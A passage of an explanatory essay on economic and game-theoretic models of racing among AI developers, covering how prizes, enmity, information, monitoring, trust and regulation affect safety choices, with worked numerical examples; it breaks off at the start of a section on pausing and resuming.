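# Economic models of competition among AI developers, and what politics, law and public opinion change in them

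## What a race model contains and what it leaves out

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each earns more if it stays ahead of the others, and each may raise the chance of a catastrophe by moving quickly. Economists and game theorists study this situation with race models, which are games where developers choose how fast and how safely to build a technology and gain from being early. Solving the game predicts the pace at which capability advances and often each developer's safety effort, the time and resources it devotes to lowering the chance of disaster.

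Most race models contain developers and little else. They leave out governments, courts, voters, users and employees, or represent them as a number that nobody in the model can change. Some of these simplifications don't affect the predicted pace of development, but others reverse the prediction.

Race models descend from the patent-race models that economists built from 1979 through the 1980s. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge this origin in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and add a disaster that ends every firm's profits, which the older models lacked. Models with a single planner, such as Jones's 2024 analysis of how much existential risk to accept for faster growth, contain no race because the planner has no rival.

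### The parts of a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, a payoff for every combination of choices, and rules about who knows what. In most race models the players are developers that want profit, though in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) they are two states.

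Race models differ considerably in the choices they give developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each developer splits scarce resources between speed and safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a developer advances at full speed and chooses only when to stop permanently. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which followed two months later, lets developers change their speed at any moment and resume after a pause.

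A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for one player. It usually combines the profit, the wait before it arrives and the chance that a disaster wipes it out. Information can matter as much as profit. In the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, each developer sees at once that its rival has stopped. When Fudenberg and Koh make that news arrive very late, both developers may keep racing forever, because one that stops cannot count on its rival to respond soon.

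To make a prediction from these parts, modellers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. It also does not always determine what will happen, because there can be more than one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one they will choose.

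### Prize, contest and shared disaster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the forces that make a race a race. The prize is the extra profit or power that goes to the developer that leads, on top of whatever its business is worth anyway. The contest is the part of the model that turns an early arrival into a better chance of the prize. In Gan's version, developer $n$ wins with probability

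$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}},$$

where $T_n$ is the month in which it reaches the goal and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the contest rewards being early. At $\kappa = 0$ the prize is a lottery that ignores speed. At very high values the first to arrive wins almost for certain. In between, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Only the differences between arrival dates count, so if every developer arrived a month sooner, nobody's chance would move. The effort that each spends on getting ahead cancels out across the group.

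In these models, a disaster destroys every developer's payoff, whichever developer caused it. Modellers describe its likelihood with a hazard, the rate at which it occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of disaster of about 11 percent over a year.

Shared danger creates an externality, which is an effect of a choice on people who had no part in it and whom the chooser does not compensate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The harm to victims is not part of the company's development costs, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

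A developer's speed can endanger both its rivals and the public. In Gan's model, each of $N$ equal developers counts only one $N$th of the danger that its own speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals. The payoffs don't include the public, so even if the developers acted as one company, they would slow down only as far as their own stakes justified.

### Two developers, careful or fast

A small table can show the mechanism. Developers A and B each choose to be careful or fast, and each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

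| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be fast or careful. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by being fast in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be fast and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which two companies race over several rounds. In each round, unsafe development gains a company more than safe development, whatever its rival does. At the end, a company may lose everything, and the chance of this rises with its own unsafe choices.

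One way to break down the table's invented payoffs is to suppose that going fast moves 1.5 of expected prize from the rival to oneself and adds danger that lowers each developer's payoff by 0.5. A lone fast developer then gets 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4, and its careful rival gets 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. When both go fast, the prize transfers cancel, each suffers the danger twice, and each gets 2. The hazard externality is the 0.5 that a fast developer's danger takes from its rival. Making each developer bear that loss as well as its own would not stop the race, since going fast would still gain it 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Removing the prize transfer would stop the race, because going fast would then only lower a developer's own payoff by 0.5. In this example, competition for the prize drives the race more than the externality does. With a smaller prize and a larger danger, the externality could matter more.

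If a regulator charges every fast developer a penalty, a fast developer earns 4 minus the penalty against a careful rival and 2 minus the penalty against a fast one, while a careful developer still earns 3 and 1. Care becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, only when the penalty exceeds 1. A penalty of 0.9 makes fast developers poorer without slowing them down. If the state also gives fast developers a subsidy of 1, say through cheap electricity, they earn 5 and 3 before the penalty, and the penalty must now exceed 2. A penalty of 1.5 would therefore end the race without the subsidy but not with it.

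Real developers' payoffs may differ from these. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. Both men seem to prefer mutual care, with its payoff of 3, to mutual speed, with its payoff of 2. It is less clear whether they would also go fast while everyone else held back, for a payoff of 4. This matters because if a lone fast developer got only 2.5, mutual care would be an equilibrium alongside mutual speed, and the obstacle to reaching it would be mistrust.

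### Three ways to bring in a missing factor

The penalty and the subsidy each change a number in the payoffs, which is the easiest way to add a missing factor to a model. The modeller subtracts a fine, an expected damages award or the revenue lost to angry users from the relevant payoffs, or adds a tax credit to them. The factor is exogenous, meaning that it is set outside the model and does not change when developers respond to it.

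Governments, voters and users also react, so a modeller can add them as players with aims of their own. Their conduct is then endogenous, meaning that it results from choices within the game. Suppose a government announces a penalty of 1.5 for going fast, which would be enough to deter developers who expected to pay it. But suppose also that, once both developers have gone fast, collecting the money would cost the government more in lost investment than it would gain. The government will then let them off, and because the developers can foresee this, they treat the penalty as zero. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, which they concede is a simplification. Within a state there are what they call nested games. A ruling party in the United States, for example, also competes to keep the presidency every four years, and may make choices that the country's long-run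 interest would rule out.

A third treatment changes which choices are available. A ban that nobody can break removes the option to go fast, so each developer gets 3 however large the prize is. A ban that developers can break works as a penalty, and a 50% chance of a fine of 1.5 is an expected penalty of only 0.75, which is too small to deter them. A verified agreement adds a choice, which is to stay careful for as long as the other side does and go fast once it stops. Suppose both developers adopt this plan, but B breaks the agreement at the start of the race. If payoffs accrue evenly over the race, B earns at a rate of 4 until A notices and 2 afterwards. If A takes a share $x$ of the race to notice, B gets $2 + 2x$ in total, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. The agreement therefore holds if A notices before the race is half over.

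Mutual care is now an equilibrium, even though the payoffs in the table have not changed. Mutual speed is still an equilibrium too, because a developer that expects its rival to go fast from the start does best by going fast itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find the same pressure in a much richer model, where restraint is harder to sustain the longer developers can hide new capabilities before deploying them.

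### When an omission matters

Modellers leave things out deliberately, to keep their models simple, and also because they lack measurements. Roussel and colleagues describe a trade-off between simplicity and realism, and warn that extra detail can make a model opaque and narrow its use. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) said in *Racing to the Precipice* that their simple model could still give useful insights. Gan's work shows the shortage of measurements. Gan fits a model to one assumed racing speed, which fixes only the product of the contest's sensitivity and the prize's share of industry value, so the modeller has to assume one of the two. Adding a factor for elections or lawsuits would add more numbers that have to be assumed.

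One omission can also make another necessary. Gan leaves out the revenue from serving customers, the benefit to consumers, foreign rivals, and losses outside the developers' own stakes. Because serving customers earns nothing in the model, a developer free to set its own safety effort would move all the computing it uses for customers into safety, which no real company would do. Gan therefore holds safety effort fixed.

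Leaving a factor out of a model is harmless if it would change the payoff of every choice by the same amount. A licence fee of 0.5 lowers every payoff in the table by 0.5, so it doesn't affect what the developers choose as long as both stay in business. The omission is also harmless if the factor is too small to change their choices, like the penalty of 0.9. In other cases, knowing the direction of the error can be enough to judge which findings still hold. The developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if developers counted any of society's losses. Including those losses would therefore not undermine their finding that self-interested developers can sometimes hold back, but it could undermine their finding that developers always race when risk is low.

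Results reverse when a factor crosses a threshold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the thresholds for a race between two companies that each develop either always safely or always unsafely. If both are safe, they earn 59 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 provided it avoids a disaster that would affect it alone, and its safe rival earns 5.4. When the chance of that disaster is below about 51 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92 percent, both are safe, and in between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. The model of Roussel and colleagues has the same three zones, but they depend on the harm from losing control of the technology. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, their formulas make mutual racing the only equilibrium until that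 harm reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher shared risk does not deter racing, while well-designed private liability can. The two-developer table shows how this can happen. If B will go fast regardless, and one fast developer is enough to create the whole danger, a bigger disaster lowers A's payoff by the same amount whether A is careful or fast, so it does not affect A's choice. Liability that falls only on fast developers does affect it, because A can avoid the liability by being careful. The effect of a higher risk therefore depends on whether a developer's own restraint removes any danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues it does, since a state that pauses and still wins avoids catastrophe altogether.

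Some factors that race models leave out change which problem a policy has to solve. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when developers deploy their systems. The advantage of moving first leads to premature deployment. But developers can also learn from a rival's experience, which gives each a reason to wait for the other, and too few enter. A penalty on early deployment helps with premature entry but makes excessive waiting worse.

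## One-shot races: trading safety for the lead

Real developers can take more or fewer precautions, and their choice may depend on how far ahead they are. *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues published as a technical report in 2013 and in *AI & Society* in 2016, models both features. The race is a one-shot game in which each developer makes a single choice and learns the result immediately.

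### How safe the leader can afford to be

Each developer in the model has a fixed capability $c$, which is its skill at building AI. It chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is $c - s$, and the developer with the highest score builds the AI first. The danger depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

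A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the developer gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At $e = 0$ it doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity measures only what a developer loses when a rival succeeds, so a company that bears no grudge still has high enmity if the winner takes the whole market.

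Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and let $\Delta$ be the leader's lead in capability over the runner-up. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the runner-up can overtake it. To do that, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's. Overtaking is then worth about $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, because that is the probability that its own AI succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

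$$s - \Delta = (1 - e)s, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The runner-up would overtake the leader if the leader's safety were above $\Delta/e$, and the leader would be running an unnecessary risk if its safety were lower. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses $\min(1, \Delta/e)$.

The model measures lead and safety on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 is worth as much in the race as dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. With that lead and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05. Overtaking would then be worth about 0.05 to it, the same as losing, which is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, and once the lead is at least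 as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution.

The runner-up never wins in this equilibrium and never runs its AI. It still determines how dangerous the race is, because the leader has to stay fast enough to make overtaking unattractive.

### More developers and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for developers that know less. In one version, each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In another, it doesn't know its own either. They thought this second version was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations had a fair idea of their resources but not of how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it.

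All three versions assume that each developer's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a ceiling $\mu$. When the ceiling is high, developers' capabilities tend to be far apart, and skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. When the ceiling is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to win, and developers take no precautions.

The version without any knowledge is the easiest to solve. Suppose $n$ developers all choose safety $s$, and one considers being slightly less safe. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by $1/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to it and losing to an equally safe rival is worth $(1-e)s$, a difference of $es$. Being less safe also makes it more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if it wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. The two effects balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, again with a maximum of 1.

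This shows why a crowded race is more dangerous. With more developers, each is less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about a disaster that its own haste might cause. Similarly, in Gan's model, each developer counts a smaller share of the danger it adds as the number of developers grows. When capabilities are public, crowding instead adds danger by shrinking the leader's lead. With a ceiling of 2 on capability, the average gap between the best two developers is about 0.67 with two developers and 0.33 with five.

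The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for a ceiling of 2:

| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More developers generally make a race more dangerous, but they can make it slightly safer when each knows only its own capability. Developers that find themselves weak then take the risks, and if the ceiling on capability is high, a larger field makes such a developer less likely to win. With a ceiling of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two developers and 4.0 percent with five. This effect appears only where the race is already fairly safe. Based on Armstrong's result, Roussel and colleagues, whose own game has two states, expect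 that extra players would leave fewer situations where a moratorium is rational.

The table also shows that disaster is least likely when developers know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, which holds throughout the model. The paper's most surprising claim, made in its abstract, is that danger rises as developers learn more. That claim is too broad, because under the paper's formulas learning about rivals sometimes reduces the danger. With two developers and both the ceiling and the enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each also knows the other's.

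Public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge because one close rival is enough to make the leader reckless, however strong they both are. If developers know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only if all of them are weak, which is very unlikely when the maximum possible capability is high.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong's model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest that involves luck. Two states choose their safety as before, and their chances of winning follow the same formula as in Gan's contest, except that a higher score, rather than an earlier arrival, improves a state's chances. The decisiveness of the race, $m$, takes the place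 of $\kappa$, and as $m$ goes to infinity the model becomes Armstrong's. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions does more to raise a state's chance of winning. When $m$ is close to zero, cutting precautions gains a state almost nothing, so both states choose full safety.

Public information now has two opposing effects. If states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from recklessness and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing, but if they learn that they are close, both cut their precautions sharply. With a ceiling of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger until $m$ reaches about 6. Above that, public information is more dangerous than private information.

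They describe this as a result about highly decisive races, but a decisiveness of 6 is not very extreme. At that level, a state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time. The value 6 is not a general threshold either. If I apply Armstrong's formulas to the same ceiling and enmity, the chance of disaster in a perfectly decisive race is just under 50 percent with either kind of information, so the choice between secrecy and openness would hardly matter even there.

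*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, links how decisive a race to build AI is to how the technology advances. If developers can reach transformative AI by running known methods on more computing power, the value of a lead is clear to everyone and the race is decisive. Hiding capabilities would then reduce the danger. If progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, luck matters more and openness is safer. Developers' beliefs also matter, since they choose their precautions according to how decisive they think the race is. The published article warns that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk.

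Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had sped up because it wrongly believed it was behind. The case is weaker evidence for the model's central trade-off, because missile counts don't measure how many precautions the builders gave up.

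The article also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Losing developers may run dangerous systems too, which gives each developer a reason to leave safety work to the others. The losers also tend to be weaker and less careful, so giving their choices more weight raises the danger further. The formulas imply that, at an enmity of 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose a safety level 45 percent lower when winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety than when only the winner's precautions matter. This figure holds as long as the maximum safety level of 1 doesn't limit the choice in either case.

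### Racing for something not worth having

In Armstrong's model, one developer always builds the AI and no outcome is worth less than zero, so developers never have to consider whether racing is worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for the possibility that developers would be better off if nobody succeeded.

In this model, developers compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each developer divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" (the paper's word for an existential catastrophe) but delays AGI's arrival. These developers therefore choose how fast to go, unlike Armstrong's, who differ in a capability they can't change.

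If more developers share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of what it has into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the conditional risk, the chance of doom given that somebody reaches AGI, goes up. The added danger comes entirely from this shift in spending toward speed, whereas the usual worry is that competition is dangerous because it attracts more money.

The model also has a critical market size, below which developers expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets they expect to lose, but they race anyway "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda puts it in an account of the work from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A developer that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well try to win.

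Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, that doom is worth −10 to each, and that whoever builds AGI causes doom with probability 60 percent. Winning the race is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. Losing it is worth −6, because the loser bears the same danger without any chance of the prize. Both developers would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But a developer that is sure the other will build AGI if it doesn't would rather win the race, because −2 is better than −6.

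As in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a worse disaster would not deter either developer. If the loss from disaster were 100 instead of 10, winning would be worth −56 and losing −60, so winning would still be better by 4.

### Why more resources can help or hurt

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the conditional risk if the number of developers is below the critical market size, because developers put more into safety as well as speed. Above that size, extra resources raise the risk.

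The likely reason is that extra resources make the race end sooner, whoever wins. In a small market, developers expect the end to be good for them on balance. An earlier end is worth more to them, so each has more to lose by spoiling it and less need to take risks to be first. In a crowded market, developers expect the end to be bad for them on balance. An earlier end leaves them worse off, and winning becomes more urgent because only winning reduces their loss.

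Whether limiting access to computing power would make AGI safer depends on how many developers are competing. A limit would delay AGI in either case, but it would make AGI safer in a crowded market and more dangerous in a market with few developers. In the second case, a government would have to decide whether the extra time was worth the extra risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. The limit should come first because the same support would make things worse in a crowded market.

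Armstrong and colleagues also favour merging developers in most situations. Neither model includes the loss to customers from having fewer suppliers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation and their other policies can improve welfare in some environments.

### Promises, public developers and calls for regulation

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a developer that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A promise it could quietly break would not have this effect.

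Armstrong's model suggests that the effect of a binding safety promise depends on who makes it. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. If the leader bound itself to a safety of 0.5, the runner-up would overtake it with a safety just under 0.3. The race would be slightly less dangerous, but the leader's payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, so it would not make the promise. If the runner-up bound itself to total safety instead, the leader could be totally safe too and still win. The leader's payoff would rise to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.05 to 0.2. The runner-up would have lost the race anyway, so it would gain from the promise as long as the leader could be certain that it would be kept.

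A government could enter the race itself with a developer that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can provide a safer route to AGI and make private developers more cautious. The Harris School says Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

The invented numbers show how private developers might respond to a public rival with only a 10 percent chance of causing doom. Losing to it is worth −1, which is better than the −2 from winning with a 60 percent chance of doom. A private developer would want to win only if it could get its own risk below 55 percent. This depends on the public developer having a real chance of winning, because otherwise it would not change what its rivals expect. A public developer that behaved like the others would also make the race more dangerous by adding another competitor.

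The model may also explain why leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they invest billions in the technology. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a common rule slows all of them. Bueno de Mesquita says that calls for industry-wide rules therefore need not come only from a public-spirited wish for restraint. A developer that cared only about profit could want such a rule and still race until it got one. It could also want a rule because it kept new competitors out, and a public call for regulation doesn't show which motive the developer has.

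### What one-shot models take as given

Enmity strongly affects safety in Armstrong's model, but the model takes it as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage over the loser. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a promise to share extraordinary profits, which might also reduce enmity.

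The prize is also fixed in the model. If a government added a reward of 0.5 for the developer whose AI succeeded, the runner-up would have more reason to overtake the leader. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would fall from 0.25 to 0.23 at an enmity of 0.8, and from 0.5 to 0.33 at an enmity of 0.4. The reward reduces safety more when enmity is low, because developers would otherwise have little reason to compete.

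A disaster may also matter more to some competitors than to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, partly because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than it would against another democracy. The states in the model still have no voters or parties, so events inside a country cannot change how much its government fears a disaster.

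Competitors in these models also don't choose whether to enter the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme, and that a model where entry was a choice might explain why. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, policy can change the number of developers, but in practice a large prize would presumably attract new ones after a merger removed others.

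Developers in Armstrong's model also can't reconsider their precautions as the danger becomes clearer. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one reader objected that a developer's leaders might invest far more in safety once they believed their own work posed an existential risk. Another proposed adding a parameter for a government regulator, which the model lacks.

Suppose a regulator set a minimum safety level of 0.3 for every developer in a race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8. The runner-up could no longer cut its safety below 0.3, so the leader could raise its own to 0.5 without losing. The chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 50 percent, as much as if enmity had halved. But if the rule applied only to the leader, the runner-up would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 percent.

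## Races over time: when developers stop or release

In a race that takes time, a developer can stop when the danger becomes too great or hold back a finished system for more testing, and its rivals can respond. How far the technology advances depends heavily on what developers can find out about each other.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that two developers each advance at the same constant speed until they stop, so a developer's technology level is the time it has spent racing. Stopping is permanent because a developer that has broken up its teams may find it too costly to rebuild them. A developer that has stopped still earns a profit from its existing technology, which rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears only when both developers have stopped,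 so a developer that stops alone gives up its own growth and remains in danger.

Let $\pi(x, y)$ be the profit of a developer with technology $x$ whose rival has technology $y$. Suppose that both are at level $t$ and that one of them believes the other will never advance again. If it continues for a moment longer, all its future profits grow by some proportion, but a disaster may wipe them out. It should stop once

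$$\left.\frac{\partial \log \pi(x,y)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=y=t} \le \lambda(t),$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the hazard. The left side is the proportional growth in profit that comes from the developer's own progress. If that growth is 8 percent a month, the developer continues at a hazard of 5 percent a month and stops at 9 percent. Its patience doesn't matter, because growth and disaster both act on the same future profits.

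The lowest technology level that meets this condition is a ceiling on the race. Continuing looks most profitable to a developer that believes its rival is frozen, since a rival that kept advancing would reduce its profits. At the ceiling, continuing isn't worthwhile even under that belief. A developer that stops there also knows that its rival will see it stop. The rival then faces a competitor that really is frozen, makes the same calculation and stops too.

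There is also a floor, the level where a monopolist would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces a developer's proportional gain from its own progress, so a developer with a rival has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. In every equilibrium, the more advanced technology ends up between the floor and the ceiling.

Suppose profit is $(1+x)^{0.5}/(1+y)^b$, where $b$ measures how much the rival's progress reduces profit, and the hazard is always 0.05. A developer's own progress then raises its profit at the rate $0.5/(1+t)$, which falls to 0.05 at $t = 9$. The rival's technology doesn't affect this rate, so the floor is also 9 and both developers stop there. If the hazard is 0.025, they stop at 19. A political backlash that reduced profits as the technology advanced would make them stop earlier.

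Halving the hazard slightly raises the chance of disaster in this race, from 36 to 38 percent, because the developers go to 19 instead of 9.

The two developers go to 9 whatever the value of $b$, because each ignores the profit that its progress takes from its rival. If they could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose 4 with $b = 0.25$, where the chance of disaster is 18 percent. With $b = 0.5$, they would agree not to start, because each one's progress exactly offsets the other's.

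The floor and the ceiling differ when developers compete for market share. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, market shares follow the same kind of formula as in Gan's contest, and the hazard grows as the technology advances. If the market splits evenly whatever the developers do, the floor and the ceiling are both about 1.0, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. If shares are moderately sensitive to technology, the floor is about 1.9, with a 44 percent chance of disaster, and the ceiling is about 3.5, with a 78 percent chance. In one equilibrium, both developers go to the ceiling.

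All of this depends on institutions the model doesn't include. A developer keeps earning from its technology indefinitely after it stops, so something must protect its intellectual property. Something must also prevent new companies from entering once the existing ones have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh say their argument for the ceiling extends to more than two developers, but those developers are all in the race from the beginning.

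### When news travels slowly

In Fudenberg and Koh's version with slow news, when one developer stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, the stopped developer's profits shrink and the danger continues.

They illustrate this with profits that grow at a rate of 0.5 from a developer's own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1, with all four rates per unit of time. Since the hazard is higher than the growth rate, developers that could observe each other perfectly would stop at once. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 times if the rival never finds out.

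Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If the delay is shorter, both developers eventually stop in every equilibrium. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. With an average delay of 15 and an average wait of 1 for a disaster, the news has only a one in sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster, but that is enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

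When news travels faster than this, developers don't stop immediately, because each would prefer to stop second. The one that stops second ends up with better technology and takes no risk that its rival will fail to follow. When news is fast, a developer in this example gains about 7.5 times the average delay by going second, but each loses about 7.5 for every unit of time that both hold out. Neither therefore benefits from holding out much longer than the news takes to travel. More generally, the expected overshoot of the ceiling is of the same order as the average delay, so it shrinks to zero as monitoring gets faster.

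Fudenberg and Koh's bound on the overshoot assumes that a rival's progress keeps hurting a developer by at least some fixed proportion, however advanced the technology becomes. The bound doesn't apply to the example with stopping points of 9 and 19, because the harm from a rival's progress fades as that race goes on.

In the model, news of a stop arrives at a fixed rate, costs nothing and is never wrong, and nobody has to monitor the developers. In practice, somebody would have to check whether a developer had stopped or was continuing in secret, and a developer could gain by pretending to have stopped. Inspectors with the right to enter a developer's premises might do this, or employees who could report a hidden project without losing their jobs. How quickly news arrived would then depend on laws and budgets, which developers might lobby to change.

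### When a rival might never stop

So far, each developer has known that its rival would respond sensibly to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust is the probability a developer assigns to its rival being rational. A rational developer whose government wouldn't let it stop would look the same to its rival as a crazy one, so trust in a developer may depend partly on trust in its government.

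With the same numbers and an average delay of 2, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

- Below about 9 percent, both developers race forever in every equilibrium. A developer that stopped would be too likely to find that its rival did not follow.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational developers may stop together or race forever. Each is willing to stop at an agreed moment but not to go first.
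- Above about 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because it is worth stopping first. At 50 percent trust, two rational developers fail to stop at most 4.4 percent of the time.

These thresholds are low because the invented hazard is high compared with the growth in profits. High trust doesn't remove the danger from a rival that is actually crazy. If each developer has a 50 percent chance of being crazy, then in three cases out of four at least one of them is crazy and disaster is certain.

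Faster monitoring can destroy an agreement to stop together. Suppose two developers have agreed to stop today. Either one could instead continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. If news takes a long time to arrive, this is dangerous, because both developers may be destroyed during the wait. If news arrives fairly quickly, waiting adds little danger and protects the developer from a crazy rival. Both developers then prefer to wait, so neither stops.

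The problem goes away when news travels even faster, because a developer can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once. With trust of about 8 percent, stopping together is an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than 2.3. Between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, it is worth stopping first. A government that improved monitoring enough to cut the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore make things worse, unless it also gave the developers more reason to trust each other.

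### Pausing and starting again

Irreversible stopping makes restraint easier in one respect, since a developer that has stopped can't resume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets developers resume after a pause. It also adds a safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research or of public preparedness. The threshold rises at a constant speed, and there is danger only while the more advanced developer is above it. After a pause above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

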